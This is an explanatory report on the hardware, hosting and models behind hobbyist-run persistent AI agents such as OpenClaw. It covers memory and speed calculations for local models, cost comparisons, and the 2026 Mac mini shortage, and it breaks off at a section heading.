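# What hobbyist-run AI agents run on: hardware, hosting and models

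## The agent program and the model can run in different places

A persistent agent is an AI agent that stays running, keeps memory between sessions and can act on a schedule without a new request. Its owner usually writes to it through an ordinary messaging app, and it can read files, send email, use a web browser and run commands on a computer. It consists of an agent program and a model. The agent program, which developers also call a "harness" or "gateway", connects to the messaging apps, keeps the memory and carries out the actions. The model, a system of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, receives text from the agent program and returns text. The two can run on the same computer or on different continents, so an owner who says that an agent "runs on my Mac mini", Apple's small desktop computer, may mean that both run there or that only the agent program does.

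### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

The best-known agent program is OpenClaw, free and open-source software by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It began in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages and was then called Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic. When he announced the name OpenClaw, Steinberger said that Anthropic's lawyers had asked him to rename Clawdbot. According to the project's own history, he changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw on 30 January.

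The project grew very fast. The blogger Willison (2026) counted 10,000 commits (saved changes to the code) from 600 contributors in less than three months, and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site that holds the code. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, so the count doesn't show how many people installed the program or what they ran it on.

In February 2026 Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he would join OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would keep supporting the project, Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. The foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff. OpenAI is one of its major donors and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation. The program remains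 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and run it.

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is a second program of the same type. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, an owner can schedule a prompt to run at a fixed interval within an ongoing conversation, for example to check a website every ten minutes. The owner can also use a scheduler that opens a new session each time and keeps working after the program restarts.

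### One request, step by step

For example, an owner might send a Telegram message asking the agent to move a dentist's appointment to Friday. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the main stages, which amount to six steps in this case.

1. The message travels through Telegram's servers to the host machine, the computer on which the agent program runs. There the gateway picks it up, an always-on process in the description that Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, give of OpenClaw's design. A timer on the host machine can start the cycle just as well as a message.
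2. Still on the host machine, the agent program assembles the context, which is everything the model will get to read this time. OpenClaw combines a base prompt, descriptions of the agent's skills, files with the agent's instructions and notes about the owner, and the earlier conversation.
3. The agent program sends the context to a model for inference, the running of a model to produce output. This step may happen in a data centre. In that case the context leaves the host machine as a standard request over the internet, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains. Otherwise it goes to model software on the host machine, or to another computer in the house.
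4. The output is either a reply in plain text or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as list Friday's free hours in the calendar. The model cannot open the calendar. The agent program checks the form of the request and runs the tool on the host machine, although the tool may itself contact an online calendar service. The result goes back to the model, and inference and tool use alternate until a final reply comes out.
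5. The agent program saves the transcript, and any facts worth keeping, on the host machine.
6. The agent program sends the reply back through Telegram.

One errand can therefore take several rounds of inference, while the memory and tool runs stay on the host machine. To check how much stays there, Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine, copied the disk at each stage of use and compared the copies. They found nearly all the settings, login credentials, memory files, scheduled jobs and full transcripts of conversations and tool runs in one hidden folder. They call the arrangement "cloud-mediated reasoning, local execution", which fits any agent whose model runs in a data centre. The files can stay at home, but a model company receives whatever part of them the agent program puts into the context, so OpenClaw's slogan, "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data.",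 is only partly true of such agents.

The agent program goes through almost the same cycle wherever the model runs, and the location is little more than a setting. By default, OpenClaw cancels a request to a cloud model after 120 seconds without output, but it gives a self-hosted model 300 seconds because home hardware can be slow.

The timer causes model use even on days when the owner asks for nothing. By default, OpenClaw starts a turn every 30 minutes, or every hour with certain Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. That makes 48 or 24 turns a day without any message from the owner. These turns may accomplish little. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers probe a group of OpenClaw agents over two weeks and found that people had set off most of the agents' actions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run. An upgrade during the study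 fixed some of the faults, but the agents still did not plan work for themselves without explicit instructions. The study used an early version of the software, but it is a reason to read "persistent" as describing what the set-up allows, and to expect agents to differ widely in what they do with it.

### Two questions inside one

Someone asking what hobbyists' agents run on might offer four choices: a home computer with a graphics card (GPU), a Mac mini, a VPS or a frontier API. A VPS (virtual private server) is a rented share of a data-centre machine, usually without a GPU. A frontier API lets a program send requests to one of the most capable commercial models.

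The list mixes places to run the agent program, such as a VPS, with sources of inference, such as a frontier API. An owner whose VPS or Mac mini calls Claude would therefore have to tick two boxes. *OpenClaw on a Mac mini*, a blog post by the company Operator, explains that in such a setup the model runs on the provider's servers, while the Mac coordinates, holds the messaging connection open and stores a few files. The agent is hosted at home but doesn't use a local model, and a cheap rented server could do the Mac's job.

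Where the agent program runs and where the model runs are best treated as separate questions. The program can run on a home computer, on a VPS or under managed hosting, where a service runs it for the customer. The model can be local, running on the agent owner's own hardware, or hosted, running in a company's data centre.

Hosted models can be closed or open-weight. A closed model, such as Claude, is available only through its developer or the developer's licensed partners. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one whose parameters (the numbers fixed by training) anyone can download. Many companies rent out inference on open-weight models, so people can use them without running them at home. The companies offer this either directly or through a model router, a service such as OpenRouter that passes requests to many model providers through one account.

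| Host machine | Local model | Hosted open-weight model | Hosted closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer | A desktop PC with a graphics card runs both OpenClaw and a Nemotron model from Nvidia | A Mac mini runs OpenClaw and calls Kimi K2.5 through a model router | A Mac mini runs OpenClaw and calls Claude |
| VPS | Unusual: a rented server runs Hermes Agent and calls a model on the owner's PC at home | A rented server runs Hermes Agent and calls Kimi K2.5 | A rented server runs OpenClaw and calls Claude |
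| Managed hosting | No realistic case | A service runs the customer's agent, which calls a DeepSeek model | A service runs the customer's agent, which calls a GPT model from OpenAI |

When most people hear that an agent "runs at home", they picture both the agent program and the model on a home computer. The chip maker Nvidia markets NemoClaw for this setup. It installs OpenClaw and open-weight Nemotron models with a single command. Whether a useful model fits on a home computer depends mainly on memory. Apple's recent computers have an advantage because their processor and graphics unit share the same memory, called unified memory, so a large model can fit without a separate graphics card. Owners can also reduce the memory a model needs through quantization, which stores its parameters with fewer bits but lowers its quality somewhat.

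Shapira and colleagues' agents belong in the VPS row. Each ran on its own rented virtual machine at the hosting company Fly.io. Two used Claude Opus 4.6, which must have run elsewhere because Claude is closed. The other four used Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, but each agent had a storage volume of only 20 gigabytes. That is far too small for a model of that size, so Kimi almost certainly ran elsewhere too.

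Labels in product descriptions can be ambiguous about where an agent runs. DigitalOcean offers a one-click OpenClaw installation and describes the result as "local-first" and as running on the developer's own infrastructure, although that infrastructure is a server the developer rents from DigitalOcean. "Self-hosted" is ambiguous in the same way, so a survey respondent who ticks it could belong in either of the first two rows.

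With managed hosting, the provider does the maintenance that someone renting a VPS has to do themselves. Operator's *Where to host OpenClaw* describes this work, which includes installing updates, setting up a firewall and repairing the gateway when it fails. Some early offers of managed hosting were not real products. In February 2026 Willison looked at one that its founder had billed as an easy, secure version of OpenClaw, and found that visitors could only reserve a name.

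Some set-ups are hard to place in the table. An owner may rent a data-centre machine with a graphics processor and install an open-weight model on it. This counts as a hosted model because a company holds the hardware, even though the owner chose and installed everything. An agent can also move between columns within a day. Nous Research's *Agent loop* describes how Hermes Agent can switch to another model or provider when the first one fails, and OpenClaw also supports fallback models. An agent that uses a local model first and Claude as a fallback belongs in two cells, but a questionnaire that allows only one answer can't record both.

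Where the agent program and the model run also affects shutoff leverage, the practical ability of someone other than the owner to stop an agent. A hosting company can switch off the VPS that the agent program runs on. A model company can refuse the agent's requests, though the agent may then switch to a fallback model. An agent that runs on a home computer with a local model depends on neither company.

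### What to count

Which setup is most common still depends on whether one counts owners, installed agents, active agents, tokens or money. Tokens are the units of text, roughly short words or parts of words, that models read and write and that companies bill for.

An invented example shows how much results can differ depending on the unit counted. Nine of ten owners have each installed one agent that uses a closed model, but four of the nine have switched theirs off. The five remaining agents each use 1 million tokens a day. The tenth owner has three agents that use a hosted open-weight model, each using 10 million tokens a day. The closed model costs $5 per million tokens, and the open-weight model costs 50 cents.

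| Unit | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 9 | 1 |
| Installed agents | 9 | 3 |
| Active agents | 5 | 3 |
| Tokens per day | 5 million | 30 million |
| Spending per day | $25 | $15 |

Nine in ten owners prefer the closed model, but it handles only a seventh of the tokens because one heavy user runs an open-weight model. The closed model still leads in spending because it costs more per token. If the heavy user moved the open-weight model to a home computer, no company would have a record of those 30 million tokens, even though the user's three agents would run exactly as before.

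Owners or active agents are the natural unit for measuring which set-ups people choose, and tokens are the natural unit for measuring which models do the agents' thinking. A count of active agents can include abandoned ones, because an agent that its owner forgot but never switched off may still call a model 48 times a day and appear active in the provider's records.

No census of persistent agents exists in any of these units. The largest figure in circulation is the OpenClaw foundation's claim of 4.5 million "new claws" every week, which counts agents created. That rate would produce more than 230 million a year, so a large share are presumably tests, reinstallations or agents that ran for an afternoon. The figure also doesn't show which hosts or models the agents use. Specialists' impressions are not much more precise. Gruber and Hilgert chose Linux for their experiment partly because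 OpenClaw "is commonly run on cloud VMs" (rented virtual machines), but they gave no number.

Five kinds of partial evidence remain, and they measure different things. Engineering limits rule out set-ups that an ordinary owner could not run or afford, but they don't show how many people use the others. Hardware sales figures give the number of machines sold, whatever the buyers use them for. Hosting data and internet scans give numbers of servers and installations. Community surveys and forum polls cover only the owners who chose to answer. Model-router statistics measure tokens, and only for hosted models whose traffic passes through the router.

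## What each setup can run and what it costs

An agent program that calls a hosted model needs very little computing power. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such programs, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, on one Linux machine with 16 processor cores and no graphics processor. Each program had to fix 350 real software bugs, three at a time. All model calls went through OpenRouter, so the machine ran only the agent programs and the tests that checked the fixes.

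A personal agent needs far less. OpenClaw uses about 250 megabytes of memory when idle, and a VPS with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory is enough to run it, according to TechRadar's *Best hardware options for deploying OpenClaw*. An $80 Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, also works, because most of the wait is for the model company's reply. Web browsing is the most demanding part, since one complicated page can use 70 to 150 megabytes of memory.

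Engineering therefore rules out almost no host machine for an agent with a hosted model. The real limits apply to local models.

### Whether a local model fits

A local model runs at a useful speed only if its weights (its parameters) fit in the graphics card's memory or, on a machine such as a Mac, in unified memory. The space they take is easy to work out:

weight memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

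Qwen3.6 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026, has 27 billion parameters and is "dense", meaning it uses all of them for every token. The parameters take up 54 GB at 16 bits each, or 13.5 GB when quantized to 4 bits.

Qwen3.6 35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 35 billion parameters are in separate blocks called experts, and a small selector picks a few of these blocks for each token. Only about 3 billion parameters are active for any one token, which is what "A3B" means. All 35 billion still have to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up 17.5 GB.

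The downloadable files are slightly larger, at 15 GB and 19 GB according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Quantized files usually keep some parameters at higher precision.

The weights are only part of the total. A model also keeps a context cache, which holds intermediate results for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the context. Boudro (2026), in *Best GPUs for Local LLMs in 2026*, gives the formula for a cache stored at 16 bits:

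cache in bytes = layers × key-value heads × head dimension × 2 × 2 × tokens

Each model has a fixed number of layers and heads and a fixed head dimension. The formula includes one factor of 2 because the cache stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, and another because each number takes two bytes. Qwen3-32B, an older dense model, has 64 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, so its cache takes a quarter of a megabyte per token. A context of 8,000 tokens needs about 2 GB, and one of 32,000 tokens needs about 8 GB.

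Newer designs need much less memory for the cache. The blogger adlrocha writes in *In a quest to becoming AI-independent* that only 10 of the 40 layers in the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.6 keep a full cache, so going from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens adds only about 0.8 GB. If the dense 27B model saves in the same proportion, its cache at 64,000 tokens would take about 4 GB, compared with 16 GB for the older design.

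That length matters because Ollama, a popular program for running local models, recommends a 64,000-token context for agents. Boudro notes that Ollama's default on graphics cards with less than 24 GB of memory is 4,000 tokens, so an owner who doesn't change it may get an agent that loses track of its instructions.

Neither example model fits on a 16 GB Mac mini. The 27B file would leave only 1 GB for macOS, the agent program and the cache, and the 35B file is larger than the machine's memory. TechRadar suggests models of about 8 billion parameters for this machine. A 24 GB RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card still popular for local models, holds either example with a 64,000-token cache and a little memory to spare. A machine with 128 GB of unified memory has more than 100 GB left over with either model.

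An owner who bought the cheapest Mac mini for an agent is almost certainly calling a hosted model or running a much weaker local one.

### How fast a local model can write

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch all the active weights from memory. Fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. This sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

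Bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. At 4 bits per weight, the active weights take up 13.5 GB in the dense model and 1.5 GB in the mixture of experts.

| Machine | Bandwidth | 27B dense, ceiling | 35B mixture, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac mini M4, 16 GB | 120 GB/s | Does not fit (9 tokens/s if it did) | Does not fit (80 if it did) |
| PC with RTX 3090, 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 69 tokens/s | 624 tokens/s |
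| MacBook Pro M5 Max, 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 45 tokens/s | 409 tokens/s |
| Mini PC with AMD Ryzen AI Max+, 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 19 tokens/s | 171 tokens/s |

The two 128 GB machines can hold the same models, but one has more than twice the memory bandwidth of the other. The RTX 3090 has less than a fifth as much memory as either machine, but it runs any model that fits on it faster than both.

Real machines get fairly close to the formula's ceiling with dense models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives 8 to 12 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter dense model on an M4 Max, against a ceiling of about 14. For mixtures of experts, the formula's estimate is much too high. The same laptop ran gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 5.1 billion active parameters, at 40 to 60 tokens per second against a ceiling of more than 200. If the 35B mixture also reaches about a quarter of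 its ceiling, it would generate roughly 150 tokens per second on an RTX 3090 and roughly 100 on the M5 Max.

Both figures are for short contexts. The article reports that writing speed on the M4 Max and M5 Max falls by 30 to 50 per cent beyond about 10,000 tokens. Some newer software can exceed the ceiling by drafting several tokens and checking them in one pass over the weights.

### Why agents are harder on home hardware than chat

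Someone chatting with a local model types a few sentences and reads the answer as it appears, so they mostly notice how fast the model generates text. A model running an agent processes far more text than it generates, because it receives the full context again after every tool call.

Zheng and colleagues reported that OpenClaw, using the hosted model Qwen 3.6-flash, took about 1.3 billion input tokens and 9.5 million output tokens for the 350 bug fixes, or about 140 input tokens for each output token. A typical fix took 68 turns with an average context of about 50,000 tokens. Other models used between roughly 20 and 190 input tokens for each output token. A simpler task, such as moving a dentist's appointment, would take only a few turns, but even a short task starts with thousands of tokens of instructions.

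Caching avoids most of this reading. In that run, 97 per cent of the input was text that the provider had processed in an earlier turn, which left fewer than four new input tokens for each output token. A home machine can reuse its cache in the same way, but it has to start over if the model software restarts, another conversation pushes the cache out of memory, or the agent program changes something near the beginning of the context.

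Home machines struggle when they have to start over. A processor can read many tokens in parallel, so its reading speed depends mainly on how fast it can do arithmetic and much less on memory bandwidth. Reading takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so 50,000 tokens take 2.7 quadrillion operations with the 27B dense model and 0.3 quadrillion with the 35B mixture.

Measured reading speeds vary widely between setups. An RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, read 8,400 tokens in under a second with a 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B. At that rate, 50,000 tokens would take about five seconds. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop with 128 GB of unified memory, read about 550 tokens per second with a cut-down DeepSeek V4 Flash, so 50,000 tokens would take about a minute and a half. An Apple M3 Ultra with 512 GB took 80 seconds to read 8,000 tokens with the very large GLM-5.2. At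 that rate, 50,000 tokens would take about eight minutes, which exceeds OpenClaw's default limit of five minutes without output from a self-hosted model.

adlrocha's experience fits these numbers. He owns a Ryzen AI Max+ machine with 128 GB and runs Qwen3.6 27B on it for email digests, calendar digests and meeting summaries. He is happy with it for background jobs like these, but finds it too slow for running OpenClaw or Hermes Agent. In his estimate, an agent at 5 tokens per second leaves its owner waiting seconds between steps, while 40 feels instant.

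This is one owner's impression, and it depends on what the agent is for. A slow local model may be good enough for scheduled work, such as checking a mailbox overnight, because nobody is waiting for the result, even if the same model is very frustrating in conversation. Some owners might reasonably use a local model for scheduled tasks and a hosted one for everything else.

### How good local models have become

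Local models have improved a great deal on unchanged hardware. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. For each of five dates, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* looked for the best open-weight model that would fit on it and run at 5 tokens per second or more. The models' scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number.

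| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The dip in March 2025 looks like a mistake, since Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and scored higher. It doesn't affect the overall rise.

The article also describes the trend as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10.

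Most of the rise comes from mixtures of experts, which let much larger models run at a tolerable speed, and from more aggressive quantization. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, so at 4 bits it would need 142 GB and would not fit. The programmer antirez published an 80.8 GB version that stores the experts at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8, for an average of 2.3 bits per parameter.

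Artificial Analysis measured the score of 47 on the full-precision model running in a data centre, and nobody has shown that the compressed laptop version reaches it. According to the article, a 4-bit dense model usually loses 1 to 3 points, and the 2-bit mix loses somewhat more. Speed is also a problem. A 2-bit version on a 128 GB Mac generated 17 tokens per second in April 2026, shortly after the model's release.

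The runner-up, Qwen3.6 27B, matters more for hobbyists because its 4-bit file fits on a used gaming card. It scored 46, one point below the top model, and the two may score the same after quantization losses.

A general index is only a rough guide to how well a model runs an agent. Zheng and colleagues' results are more relevant because they tested models inside OpenClaw. Qwen 3.6-flash is apparently a hosted version of the mixture-of-experts model described above, since they cite Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B for it. It fixed 61 per cent of the bugs, compared with 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 77 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 78 for GPT-5.5. A model that fits on a home graphics card can evidently do real agent work, but it fails noticeably more often, and a 4-bit copy would probably do slightly worse.

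Open models as a group are closer to the frontier than this suggests. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

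The four-month figure is for models that hardly anyone can run at home. One 4-bit installation of Kimi K2.5 used about 749 GB of graphics memory across eight professional cards. At Boudro's median used price of $11,046 per card, the cards alone would cost about $88,000.

On Epoch AI's capability index, the hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored 144.9 in February 2026. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, both in April. OpenAI's closed model o3 had passed 144.9 in April 2025, so the Qwen model, which is small enough to run at home, was at least ten months behind. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but Epoch AI estimated a similar lag in August 2025, when it found that models that fit on a single top gaming card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often tune small models for benchmarks.

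### What a month costs

The cost comparison assumes 100 bug fixes a month of the kind that Zheng and colleagues used, with OpenClaw as the agent program. This workload uses about 380 million input tokens, nearly all cached, and 2.7 million output tokens. That is a lot for someone who mainly wants reminders but modest for someone who programs every evening.

Zheng and colleagues spent $87 on 350 fixes with Qwen 3.6-flash, or about $25 per 100. TechRadar lists a suitable VPS from the host Hostinger at $6.99 a month, and a 16 GB Mac mini at $599 plus $1 to $2 a month for electricity. Boudro found a median price of $1,369 for a used RTX 3090 in August 2026. A memory chip shortage has made hardware prices unstable this year, so the hardware figures may already be out of date.

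The rest are assumptions. The hardware lasts three years and is then worth nothing. Electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The PC draws 60 watts when idle and 450 watts when working, and each fix takes six minutes. An owner without a suitable PC spends another $600 on one.

| Setup | Hardware or rent | Electricity | Hosted model | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPS, hosted Qwen 3.6-flash | $7 | – | $25 | $32 |
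| Mac mini, hosted Qwen 3.6-flash | $17 | $1–2 | $25 | $43 |
| Existing PC, used RTX 3090, local Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | $38 | $8 | – | $46 |
| New PC, used RTX 3090, local Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | $55 | $8 | – | $63 |

At this workload the VPS is cheapest, but the differences are small. The home PC uses nearly all its electricity while idling, because the card works for only about ten hours a month. Extra work therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of running a local model, but it increases the bill for a hosted one.

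Adding a used RTX 3090 to an existing PC costs about $38 a month more than renting the VPS, before any model use. Each fix with hosted Qwen 3.6-flash costs 25 cents, compared with less than a cent for electricity at home. The card breaks even at about 160 fixes a month, or five a day.

That calculation compares the card with a cheap hosted model. The result changes completely with a different one:

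| Hosted model replaced | Cost of 100 fixes | Share of bugs fixed | Break-even for the RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $14 | 80% | 280 fixes a month |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | $25 | 61% | 160 |
| GLM 5.1 | $97 | 71% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $309 | 77% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | $400 | 78% | 10 |

An owner who would otherwise pay for Claude or GPT can recover the cost of the card with a few fixes a week, but gets a weaker model. Local models compare less well with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is cheaper than Qwen 3.6-flash and fixed far more bugs. The table uses DeepSeek's peak-hour price. The off-peak price is half that, which would roughly double the number of fixes needed to break even.

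Someone who already owns a gaming PC with a suitable card has no hardware to buy, so a local model is cheaper than the VPS and Qwen 3.6-flash from the first few fixes. For those who do buy a card, assuming it will have no resale value probably overstates the cost, since its used price has more than doubled from the $600 in older buying guides. The table's metered prices for closed models are also too high for the many people who pay through flat subscriptions, which adlrocha believes companies sell below cost.

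The choice of agent program makes a large difference to the cost. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same 350 fixes cost $12 in GenericAgent, $36 in Hermes Agent, $50 in OpenClaw and $99 in ZeroClaw. Timers add a little more. If each of OpenClaw's 48 daily heartbeats reads 10,000 uncached tokens, they use 14 million tokens a month, which costs about $3.60 with Qwen 3.6-flash and $20 with GLM 5.1.

Renting a server with a graphics processor makes little sense for an agent that is idle most of the day. TechRadar puts the price at $100 to $200 a month, at least twice the monthly cost of the RTX 3090 in an existing PC.

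On cost alone, most light users would probably choose a hosted model, and local models would appeal mainly to heavy users and people who already own the hardware. Independence can also be a motive. adlrocha compares local inference to the solar panels on his house, since early buyers of solar often paid more than the grid price to be independent of the grid.

### Why people buy a Mac mini anyway

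A Mac mini that calls a hosted model does the same job as the VPS but costs about $11 a month more. A Raspberry Pi would do it for less than either, at about $3 a month including power. TechRadar's guide suggests why some owners still prefer the Mac.

The clearest reason to choose a Mac mini is iMessage, Apple's messaging service, which OpenClaw supports only on macOS. Someone whose family and friends all use iMessage can't get the same agent on a Linux server. The Mac mini also idles at 3 to 5 watts, so leaving it on all year costs very little. It takes up hardly any space and needs less setup than a Linux machine.

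Running an agent on a Mac at home only partly protects the owner's privacy. macOS can encrypt the agent's files, and no hosting company can read them, but the agent still sends its context to the model company unless the model runs locally. An owner who wants to keep everything at home needs a Mac with more memory to run the model.

A Mac mini with an M4 Pro chip and 48 GB of memory could hold either Qwen3.6 model. Its bandwidth of 273 GB/s limits it to at most 20 tokens per second with the dense model and 182 with the mixture of experts. TechRadar lists it at $1,399, which looks too low, since Apple launched the M4 Pro model at that price with half as much memory. Even at several hundred dollars more, the Mac would cost about as much as a used RTX 3090 and a basic PC to put it in. It would be slower than that PC, but quieter and far cheaper to leave running.

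## What Mac mini sales and other hardware buying show

In early 2026 the Mac mini became closely associated with OpenClaw. Owners posted pictures of their new minis, and Etsy sellers offered Mac mini stands shaped like a lobster's arm, after the program's mascot. One buyer told CNN that an Apple Store employee in New York had called the mini an "OpenClaw machine", as Eadicicco reported in *The hottest Apple product right now isn’t what you think*. These examples make the mini look like the standard machine for running a hobbyist's agent.

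Apple doesn't publish sales of individual Mac models, so the size of the trend is hard to check. The public evidence is stock levels in shops, remarks by Apple's executives, a few analysts' estimates and Apple's total Mac revenue.

### From a rumoured shortage to a real one

In January 2026, social media posts and some technology sites claimed that fans of OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, were causing a shortage of Mac minis. Resell Calendar's *No, Clawdbot is Not Causing a Mac Mini Shortage* reports no shortage at the main American retailers, although the site advises people who resell scarce goods and its readers would have welcomed one. Amazon, Best Buy, B&H and Apple could all ship immediately. Amazon was selling the $599 base model for $499, and Micro Center was selling it for $399. A few Micro Center branches had run out a week or two earlier but had already restocked.

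Hobbyists may well have been buying minis that month, but not faster than Apple could supply them.

Bulk orders were apparently harder to fill. Namespace, a company that rents out virtual Macs to software developers and coding agents, ordered a large number of Mac minis in January and received them in July, according to *KI-Boom*, an article on the German site ifun.de. Meanwhile, it built special racks and filled them with hundreds of MacBooks.

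By April individual buyers had trouble buying minis too. Eadicicco found delivery estimates of 10 to 12 weeks for some versions, and the earliest pickup date at an Apple Store in New York was in mid-July. Jacobs reported in *The Mac Mini is no longer a niche product* that Apple's website had no M4 minis with 32 GB of memory and no M4 Pro minis with 64 GB. Macs with less memory were still shipping without much delay.

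On 22 April the base mini, with 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage, became unavailable in Apple's online store. Buyers could still get an M4 mini that day by paying more for extra storage. MacRumors' *Apple Says Mac Studio and Mac Mini Will Be in Short Supply* (2026) links the base model's unavailability to the changes that followed. By 1 May Apple had stopped offering the 256 GB version worldwide, and the starting price had risen from $599 to $799. The most widely reported sell-out therefore happened at least partly because Apple was discontinuing that version.

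Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, confirmed the wider shortage on 30 April. He told investors that supply of the mini and the Mac Studio, Apple's larger and more powerful desktop, might take several months to catch up with demand. He said that both were "amazing platforms for AI and agentic tools" and that customers had recognised this faster than Apple had predicted.

The shortage lasted through the summer. On Cook's final earnings call, on 30 July, Apple warned of severe supply constraints on iPhones and Macs in the months ahead, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*. On 25 August Apple launched a new mini with either an M6 or an M5 Pro chip. It starts at $899, according to CNA's *Apple launches faster Mac mini, Mac Studio to tap AI boom*, which also reports that high demand had depleted stocks at several Apple stores.

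Apple (2026) advertised the new machine as "the leading desktop for always-on agentic computing". Apple knows what its customers order, so the slogan is weak evidence that agents matter to sales, but the company gave no figure to support it.

Evidence since then about Mac supply is mixed. Apple expects supplies to stay tight through the holiday quarter, according to AppleInsider's *Mac & iPad will be constrained at least through the end of 2026* (2026). But TechRadar's *Apple Mac mini M6 deal*, published shortly before Black Friday, lists the base M6 mini at $779 on Amazon, and the same version had already sold for $769. Retailers seldom cut the price of something they can't restock, so the cheapest mini is probably easy to get again.

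### Why the machines ran out

Francisco Jeronimo, a vice president at the market research firm IDC, made the most direct statement that hobbyists caused the shortage. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the number of people buying minis for Clawdbot had caught Apple unprepared and that nobody could have predicted it a few months earlier. Jacobs quotes the remark but gives no number for those purchases.

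Cook, however, said on the April call that the constraints came primarily from the availability of "advanced nodes", the newest chipmaking processes, which factories use to make Apple's processors. Fortune (2026) presents demand from AI users as the other factor in his account. Constellation Research's *Apple Q2 better than expected, but supply chain constraints, memory costs loom* quotes him as adding that Apple had less flexibility than usual in its Mac supply chain for the June quarter.

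Creative Strategies' *Apple Q2 FY2026 Earnings Analysis* lists the MacBook Neo, Apple's new budget laptop, as scarce alongside the mini and the Studio. The Neo sold well to people who had never owned a Mac or who had kept an old one for years, and they presumably weren't looking for an always-on machine. A Mac could therefore run short in spring 2026 without demand from people running agents.

Companies building AI data centres were buying memory chips faster than factories could make them, and prices surged. The Next Web's *Claude AI agents are driving record Mac mini demand* (2026) describes this as a second cause of the shortage and says that desktops with 64 GB and 96 GB of memory were especially hard to find. The lack of memory chips would explain why the versions with the most memory disappeared first.

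Two analysts quoted by Jacobs doubted that explanation. Kieren Jessop of the research firm Omdia argued that a general memory problem would have disrupted more of Apple's range, and MacBook Pros with up to 128 GB were still widely available. Jeronimo thought Apple would be the last company to run out of memory. Neither argument is conclusive, because Apple could have reserved scarce memory for its more expensive laptops. The effect of memory on prices is much clearer than its effect on the April waiting times. Apple raised some Mac prices in June, and in November it said it expected memory costs to keep rising into 2027, according to *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* in The Indian Express.

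An approaching new model can also cause a shortage, since manufacturers let old stock run down before a launch. Apple did replace the mini four months later. Jessop objected that a normal run-down would have affected every version, whereas the gaps were mostly in versions with a lot of memory. The August launch also fits this explanation poorly, because Apple usually launches Macs in October or November. *Apple Caught Off Guard by AI Demand for Mac Mini* (Charlton, 2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that a boom in AI-driven sales had brought this launch forward. If that is right, the shortage was at least as much a cause of the early launch as a result of it.

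The mini's small share of Apple's Mac sales may matter more than any of these causes. Consumer Intelligence Research Partners (CIRP), which studies Apple's customers, estimates that the mini made up about 3 per cent of Apple's US Mac unit sales in 2025. CIRP's co-founder Michael Levin told reporters that increasing supply takes longer than people think, and that Apple doesn't want a year's worth of unsold minis if demand suddenly fades. With so little spare supply, a fairly small number of extra buyers could cause a long wait.

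The length of the wait is therefore a poor guide to how many extra minis people ordered.

### What the AI companies bought

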